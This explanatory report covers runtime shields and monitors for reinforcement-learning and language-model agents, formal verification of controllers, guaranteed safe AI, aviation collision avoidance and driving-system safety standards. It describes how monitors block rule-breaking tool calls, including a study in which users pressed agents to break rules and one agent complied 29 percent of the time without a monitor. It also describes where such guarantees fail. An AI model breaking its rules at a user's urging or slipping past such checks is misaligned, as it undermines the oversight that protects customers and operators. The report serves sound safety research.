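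Opening is safe up to level 3, where it leads to a level between 6 and 9, but from level 4 it could lead to 10. Closing is safe from level 4 upward. From level 4 it leads to a level between 1 and 4, but from level 3 it could lead to 0. Every level from 1 to 9 therefore has a safe choice, which always leads to a level that also has one, so the winning region is the whole range.

A monitor that checks only the current level would act too late. At level 5 the tank is well within its limits, but if the agent opens the valve there, the tank may overflow before the valve can close again.

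If we lower the upper limit to 8, opening is safe only up to level 2. Level 3 then has no safe choice, so the elimination begins there.

| Round | Levels removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Opening could lead to 9, and closing could lead to 0 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | Opening could overflow the tank, and closing could lead to level 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | The only choice that stays within the limits could lead to level 5 |

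No starting level is left, so no shield exists. A real tank might still run for months without trouble, but no controller can guarantee that it will, however much compute went into training it. The designer has to change the tank instead. If each choice lasted two steps, opening would be safe up to level 4 and closing from level 3, and a shield would exist again.

With the upper limit at 9, the shield permits only one action at each level, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. For the 100-litre tank, the shield opens the valve when the level is too low, forbids opening it above 93 litres, and otherwise mostly lets the agent learn which levels save energy. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Shielded agents found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones.

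### Monitored and unmonitored agents

An agent can learn a task well without becoming safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on a grid where they could slip into lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. The shielded agents earned high rewards early, with few violations. Some violations remained because the shields allowed a small risk of 1 or 0.1 percent.

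Most recent evaluations test language-model agents that call software tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated customer service tasks with rules such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. The paper's monitor, Agent-C, checks each tool call before it runs and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

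| Agent | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38%, 100% | 26%, 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35%, 100% | 17%, 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93%, 100% | 77%, 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70%, 100% | 42%, 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92%, 100% | 71%, 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71%, 100% | 38%, 43% |

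The monitor mattered more when users tried to get the agent to break the rules. On 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted 29 percent of the time without the monitor and never with it. Qwen3-32B took 44 percent longer per ordinary task with the monitor, 480 seconds instead of 333. Newer models may need less correction on ordinary tasks.

These completion rates leave out tasks that an agent finished by breaking a rule, so they cannot show whether blocking stops agents from finishing tasks. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate both including and excluding such tasks. In this system, a language model writes a plan, a program tries to prove that the plan follows the rules, and a monitor checks each call as the agent works. The table compares the system with and without the monitor on 50 airline tasks.

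| Model | Monitor | Completed | Completed without a violation | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 54% | 50% | 12 | $0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | 60% | 60% | 0 | $0.125 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 62% | 38% | 22 | $0.120 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 62% | 62% | 0 | $0.134 |

Blocking did no visible harm here, though GPT-5.4-mini's gain was only three tasks and may be chance. On longer tasks with files and documents, however, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 percent with no safeguards and 19 percent with the full system. With no safeguards, it completed only 12 percent of tasks without a violation, so the full system still produced more rule-following completions.

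The zeros in the violations column are less impressive than they look, because the same formulas both block calls and define violations. He and colleagues corrected some of these formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. Writing the formulas took a few hours for each set of tasks.

In other work, blocking has had mixed effects on task success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a "verifier tax", citing one study in which stopping most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking can raise success when it prevents a mistaken change the agent could not undo. The effect probably depends on whether the agent has another way to finish the task, which Soteria's verified plan provides.

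Monitors are less accurate when they have to interpret what an agent did. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the records of agents that follow written instructions, or "skills", from companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic. It caught 95.8 percent of violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct.

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor called RoboGuard against prompts designed to make a wheeled robot do harm. One language model, which never sees the user's prompts, turns general safety rules and the robot's map into an LTL formula. An automaton built from the formula then checks the plan that another language model proposes. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3 percent to under 2.5 percent, without hurting performance on safe plans. In *STeP*, a real robot arm with explicit temporal logic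 was more likely to finish its task while obeying every constraint than one without it, and the gain was largest with fragile objects.

A policy can also learn to follow a formula that it receives as input. In *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), this raised the share of simulated drone flights that satisfied the formula by 25 to 41 percentage points and lowered task success by at most 1.8 points. This approach gives no guarantee, because no component blocks the drone's mistakes. But a policy that rarely proposes a forbidden action would work well inside a shield, which would seldom have to intervene.

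### Why safety may justify structure in the monitor

A safety guarantee covers every history the agent could encounter, including untested ones. Proving it requires an explicit rule that defines exactly which histories are acceptable. A larger network may break that rule less often, but someone still has to write the rule.

The policy can then use whatever memory performs best. If the company replaces its LSTM with a transformer, the proof about the shield still holds because it doesn't depend on the LSTM. Task performance is therefore no reason to choose an automaton over learned memory in the policy, but safety can still be a reason to use one in the monitor. Robotics already works this way to some extent. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that engineers rarely trust learned controllers unconditionally in safety-critical robots,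 and pair them with a separate safety mechanism.

The rule has to be explicit, but a person doesn't have to write it. When Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules, the monitored agent scored the same as it did with the hand-written ones. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that checking an agent against a mistranslated rule can create false assurance.

### Verifying a recurrent policy directly

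The alternative is to prove that the policy itself obeys the rule. The proof still needs an explicit rule and a model of the environment, but it must also cover the policy's learned memory.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why recurrent policies are hard to verify. One approach copies the network once for each time step and analyses the result as an ordinary network, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Another turns the policy into an automaton by dividing its hidden states into regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Splitting each coordinate into three ranges would give 59,049 regions for 10 coordinates and about 1.9 quadrillion for the 32 units of the LSTM in the Prob-IRM comparison. Such methods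 therefore work only for small recurrent networks.

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the question is narrower. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to check small changes to single images. This is a much weaker result than proving what an agent with memory will do over a whole episode. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds that most methods for recurrent policies check only small input changes over a fixed number of steps. Direct proofs are possible in some cases, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) checks agents with memory against LTL formulas.

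Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing the exact share of reachable hidden states that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They estimate the share by sampling instead. By a standard bound, about 38,000 independent samples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 99.9 percent confidence, however large the network is. If none of those samples leads to a bad action, the true share is below about 0.02 percent with the same confidence, but sampling cannot show that it is zero. Their method also relies on a trained classifier to predict which hidden states the agent could reach.

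Shields also become harder to compute as the number of states grows. Ten small tanks that share a water supply, each with nine possible levels, have 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of levels. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a problem into parts and computes their shields in parallel, but concludes that shielding still needs to scale better. A shield is easier to verify than a recurrent policy mainly when the rule it enforces depends on only a few facts about the world.

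### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof holds only for the modelled environment. Suppose the tank with limits of 1 and 9 leaks and can lose 2 per step while the valve is closed. Closing the valve at level 4 could then empty the tank, although the shield permits it. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game once the environment does something the abstraction excludes, so the proof would still be correct but its guarantee would no longer apply to the leaking tank.

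Allowing for the leak in the model doesn't help, because the whole winning region disappears. Closing would be safe only from level 7, which leaves levels 4, 5 and 6 without a safe choice, and at every other level the safe-looking choice could lead to level 6. A designer may therefore have to choose between a model that leaves out real dangers and one so cautious that no shield exists. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly addresses this with shields that limit the risk for a set of possible transition probabilities, provided the set includes the real ones.

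The shield also depends on events being detected correctly. If a sensor reads level 4 as level 3, the shield forces the valve open and the tank may overflow. In the Seaquest experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state, although the agent saw only the screen. A robot's shield would have to rely on a detector.

A shield enforces the wrong rule if its formula is wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies its formula, but a language model infers that formula. The few unsafe plans that RoboGuard allowed therefore probably resulted from a formula or a map that omitted a danger.

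Many harms have no such rule. An agent might manipulate a customer into buying something, and nobody has a reliable list of the events that make up manipulation. Some precise requirements also cannot be expressed in ordinary temporal logic. *SoK* (2026) gives the example of a limit on a system's false-positive rate over a rolling window, which needs a language with arithmetic. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) adds the theoretical limit stated in its title, so a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones.

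### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of guarantee to advanced AI. Their proposal combines a world model that describes how the AI affects its environment, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. In a shield, these correspond to the abstraction, the safety automaton and the program that solves the game. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, overestimating them where possible, but it can leave out the rest.

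Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because its supporters then have to show that the world model matches the real world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is "extremely skeptical" that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a supporter's reply. One commenter asked how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough to prove that an AI will not exploit it. Another comment called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but dismissed meaningful guarantees as infeasible.

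The tank example supports both sides. Its guarantee took three lines of arithmetic to prove, but the proof was possible only because two numbers describe everything the valve can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research directions but acknowledges that suitable world models are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could learn models that programs can also analyse formally. More compute would then help with both the model and the proof, but someone would still have to measure how much the model differs from reality.

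The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple used to direct. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of course because general AI models had improved faster than expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

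The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its applications now start with cybersecurity. Software suits these methods better than a household or a conversation does, because a program is already a formal object. The proof still depends on a model of the hardware and of what an attacker can do.

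## Vehicles, aircraft and the safety standards they must meet

Aviation allows an unusually good comparison of explicit and learned control, because engineers have built collision avoidance for aircraft as hand-written rules, as a table computed by optimization, and as neural networks trained to imitate such a table. Cars provide evidence from far more miles, but their systems mix learned and explicit parts that outsiders cannot separate.

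### The rule that failed over Überlingen

Large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. When another aircraft comes too close, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its logic. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will pass and how closely. If the gap is too small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more room. Many other rules cover sensor noise, pilots who respond slowly, and when to strengthen or reverse an instruction.

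People wrote and tuned these rules over many years. The rules came to include heuristics "whose justification has been lost", according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010). An engineer could still read such a rule but could not easily tell whether it was safe to change.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that one crew was not complying and instructed the other to climb.

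TCAS version 7.0 could reverse an instruction, but not while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. Two aircraft that descend together can stay that close in altitude until they collide. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan. FlightGlobal reported that researchers had found eight other events of this kind in Europe over five years.

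This was a specification error, and the exactness of the software did not prevent it. Version 7.1 checks whether pilots are complying and allows reversals within 100 feet (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The logic therefore has to take account of which instruction it gave earlier and how the pilot responded. Engineers could trace the failure to one condition and correct it, which is an advantage of written rules, but the correction was slow. In July 2008, six years after the collision, Eurocontrol was still urging the industry to adopt the new version once revised equipment standards took effect.

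### A computed table with an explicit memory

Kochenderfer and colleagues thought that correcting individual situations would not make TCAS robust. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the rules with a table. The designers model how aircraft and pilots are likely to move, including pilots who respond late. They assign a large penalty to a near collision, a small one to each instruction, and extra penalties to reversing or strengthening an instruction. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of possible collision to find the instruction with the lowest expected total penalty in every state.

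The computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, but it was not feasible when engineers first designed TCAS. It produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In simulations, ACAS X had a 47 percent lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40 percent fewer alerts. The computation also produced a tactic that surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait briefly to see which one ends up higher, because an early instruction may turn out to be wrong.

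As the scaling argument predicts, cheap computation outperformed decades of hand-written tactics. The result still depended on what the designers modelled. ACAS X gave 38 percent more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, which the designers had not modelled. An expert team also adjusted the system over six rounds of simulation.

The memory, however, stayed explicit. A later version of the table has 33 states that record the current instruction and whether the pilot seems to be following it. The system uses the flight situation and one of these states to look up the best action, much as an agent with a reward machine does. People chose what the system should remember and what counts as a near collision, then used computation to find the best actions.

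### Checking 649 billion entries

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table with mathematical proofs. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and worked in two stages:

1. For each instruction, they derived a formula for the positions and speeds from which it is safe, and used a theorem prover to show that a pilot who follows it from there avoids a near collision.
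2. A program compared the table's instruction with these formulas at every grid point, 648,591,384,375 in all.

With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 2.3 percent of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. At these points, a different instruction from the one in the table would have been provably safe. The other 97.7 percent includes points from which no instruction is safe, so the share that the researchers proved safe is smaller.

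In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends at the same rate. If neither changes course, they cross safely. The table's advice to the climbing pilot is not to climb, so the aircraft levels off and meets the other about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the mistake largely to a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

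Many of the counterexamples may be harmless. The model assumes a pilot follows one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. The model also assumes perfect sensors and straight flight, and it ignores corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. Even so, the check found design faults before the system entered service.

Nobody could have found them by reading the table, which is too large to audit the way one could audit six rows. The check worked because the objective was precise and a program could evaluate the table at every grid point. This is better evidence for explicit objectives and automatic checking than for hand-written controllers.

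### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, directs the aircraft to turn left or right. Its lookup table was so large that *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) proposed compressing it into neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that the networks took up about a thousandth of the space.

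The compressed system has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine ranges of time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Ordinary software chooses which network to use. The system therefore keeps an explicit five-state memory of the previous instruction, and the networks replace only the lookup.

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the compressed system avoids collisions when the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys at once, and the other aircraft flies straight. Their program rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid and works backwards from every possible collision. It usually found a failure in under a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same encounters. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's way when the system turned it back into danger.

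They proved a version with rounded inputs safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks had a collision at 964 feet per second. Rounding the inputs made the proof possible because it makes the networks behave like a large table again.

These results apply to an early prototype. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table they were trained on, so some failures may come from the table. One failure seems to happen because the system starts to act only when the other aircraft is within about 60,000 feet, which is too late for a slow aircraft. The study shows that networks trained to imitate a carefully optimized table can still be unsafe, but it does not measure how much of the danger came from compressing the table.

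A developer could run millions of random tests and miss whole regions of failure, which matters for the safety standards. When altitude differences were changing, random testing produced an average of 0.07 collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, or about one in 21 million. In 150 million such simulations, no collision involved an aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, although the search had found one at 964.

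### Where driving companies put the explicit parts

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has moved towards learned components but kept explicit ones around them. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts exchange learned vectors, so engineers can train it end to end. The model also outputs explicit descriptions of objects, road layout and their properties. A separate validation layer on the car checks the paths the model proposes.

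Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes Sutton's argument in nearly the same terms. The company replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. But it rejects using a single network to turn pixels into steering, because engineers could not see how it makes decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president in charge of Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate.

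The validation layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes it as an AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning, so it is not a shield in the strict sense. The constraints may be explicit while part of the checking is learned. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps, which it compares to a memory. The maps record permanent features of the road, so the cars need another way to remember a lane closure they passed a minute ago.

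Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, combines learned perception with an explicit safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published in 2017. One of its formulas gives the minimum gap behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If both drive at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 79 metres.

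The model also needs a little memory. Two cars are in danger when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the correct response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car must brake if it has closed in on the one ahead, but if it has drifted towards its neighbour, it must stop drifting. The cars' positions alone may not show which happened, so Mobileye's rule, which is in commercial use, is a non-Markovian objective.

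Tesla relies most heavily on learning. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, explained in October 2025 that one large network turns camera images and other sensor data into driving actions. One of his reasons was that human values are hard to write down, such as when to cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and he also cited the bitter lesson. The network can also output a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings for engineers to inspect. Wayve, a British company, likewise trains a single model to go from sensor input to driving plan, without detailed maps, so that carmakers can use it in new cities and vehicles.

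### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo estimates at 32 percent, and this adds some uncertainty. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (July 2026) described an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

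Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the company has had more trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

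The company had already paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen entries into closed work zones in June. It said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

A rule against entering closed lanes would require a car that has passed the start of a closure to stay out of that lane until the closure ends. An automaton needs two states for this rule. But the public accounts do not show why the cars entered closed lanes. The detectors may have missed the cones, which would be a label error. The car may have recognised the closure and then lost track of it, or the validation layer may have had no suitable rule. An explicit memory would help only if the car lost track of the closure, and an explicit rule would help only if the validation layer lacked one.

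Waymo's good record on city streets is also hard to attribute to the validation layer. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, maps and attention as well as their software, and no fleet drives the same streets with the validation layer switched off. Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not isolate the layer's effect either, because the companies use different sensors and drive on different roads, and a person often supervises Tesla's cars.

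A company could answer the question from its own data by replaying the same recorded situations in a simulator, with and without the explicit components, and counting the collisions. It could also publish how often the validation layer rejects a path and how often a rejected path would have led to a crash.

### What the standards require

Five documents cover most of the safety requirements for aircraft and cars: two formal industry standards, one piece of regulatory guidance, one specification that may later become a standard, and the EU AI Act, which is law.

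| Document | Requirements | Traceability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011), aircraft software | Written in increasing detail, from the system's functions down to the code's design | Links between each requirement, the code and the tests, in both directions | Reviews, tests of each requirement, and measurements of how much code the tests exercise |
| EASA guidance (2024), machine learning in aviation | Intended operating conditions, performance and data quality | Links from requirements to the data and the trained model | Analysis of data, robustness and generalization, plus tests and explanations for users |
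| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, derived from those of the vehicle | Links from hazards to requirements, data and tests | An assurance argument, with monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition), autonomous products | Safety claims that the developer states and justifies | Links from each claim to an argument and its evidence | A safety case, independent assessment and data from use |
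| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | Technical documentation and automatic logs of events | A conformity assessment, with monitoring after sale |

All five require developers to state what the system must do and to provide evidence that it does so. None requires an automaton, a written rule or any other explicit structure inside the controller. A learned policy can in principle satisfy all of them, and an automaton would fail if its author could not show where its requirements came from.

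In practice, DO-178C comes closest to requiring explicit structure. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "if coffee and no decoration broken, go to u₁", three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the coffee is missing and one where only the decoration condition fails. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in loops, so one input may exercise nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about the million weights that determine its behaviour. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. A computed table like the one in ACAS X fits the standard more easily, because engineers can treat it as data and check its entries.

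EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, wrote its guidance on "learning assurance" to deal with this gap. Instead of tracing every line of code to a requirement, developers have to show that the training data cover the intended operating conditions and that the model still works on data it has not seen. The 2024 edition covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, so agents like those in this comparison would not yet have a clear path to approval. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal rules based on this work.

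ISO/PAS 8800 adds AI to the existing safety standards for vehicle electronics. It discusses redundancy and monitoring as possible safety measures, but the developer chooses among them. UL 4600 gives developers even more choice because it is based on a safety case, which Waymo (2023) describes as a formal explanation, with supporting evidence, of how a company decides that its system is safe enough for public roads. Waymo has long argued for regulation based on safety cases. A company must justify whatever its safety case relies on, whether that is an explicit monitor or statistics from miles driven.

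Of the five, the AI Act comes closest to requiring explicit memory, because it requires logs. But the logs are for people who investigate the system afterwards, and the controller need not read them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as safety components in the water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A learned controller for a town's water tank could therefore be subject to these duties. Cars and aircraft mostly would not be, because the Act leaves them to their own sectoral laws. The EU is to take the Act's requirements into account when it revises those laws.

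### Three billion hours without a failure

Some critics of detailed design requirements think regulators should need only results. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation calculated that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are slightly safer than the average human driver could save many more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. For these critics, a regulator should look at the crash rate, and it matters little whether the car's memory is an automaton or a vector.

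The argument works best for harms that happen often. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time or distance T is e^(−λT). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, a developer with no failures needs

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, so about 0.8 million miles without one would show that a self-driving car does better. Deaths are rarer, so they require more driving. From a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost that far, though any death would raise the distance required.

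Aviation sets a much lower limit. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. With λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

T = 2.996 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 100 years to complete the required 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation assumes that neither the software nor the conditions change, so a major update could restart the count.

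NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. It helps explain why DO-178C regulates how developers write and check software but does not assign it a failure rate. Simulation can supply more hours of testing, but only in situations the simulator includes, and the ACAS Xu tests show how easily random sampling misses dangerous situations.

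An average can also hide a specific defect. Philip Koopman, UL 4600's main author, argues that beating human drivers on average is not enough if a car drives recklessly in some situations or shifts risk onto pedestrians. California's regulator acted on a similar principle, without waiting for an injury on a closed freeway. It wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The requirement covers the cars' behaviour and not their architecture, so either kind of memory could meet it.

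When developers cannot collect enough hours of operation, they need another kind of evidence, and a small explicit monitor is one of the few practical ways to get it. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, allows a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify to control the aircraft, as long as a simpler, verified monitor can detect danger and hand control to a backup. The practice is not generally required. It also helps only if engineers can verify the monitor to the necessary standard, which is harder when the validation layer is partly learned, like Waymo's.
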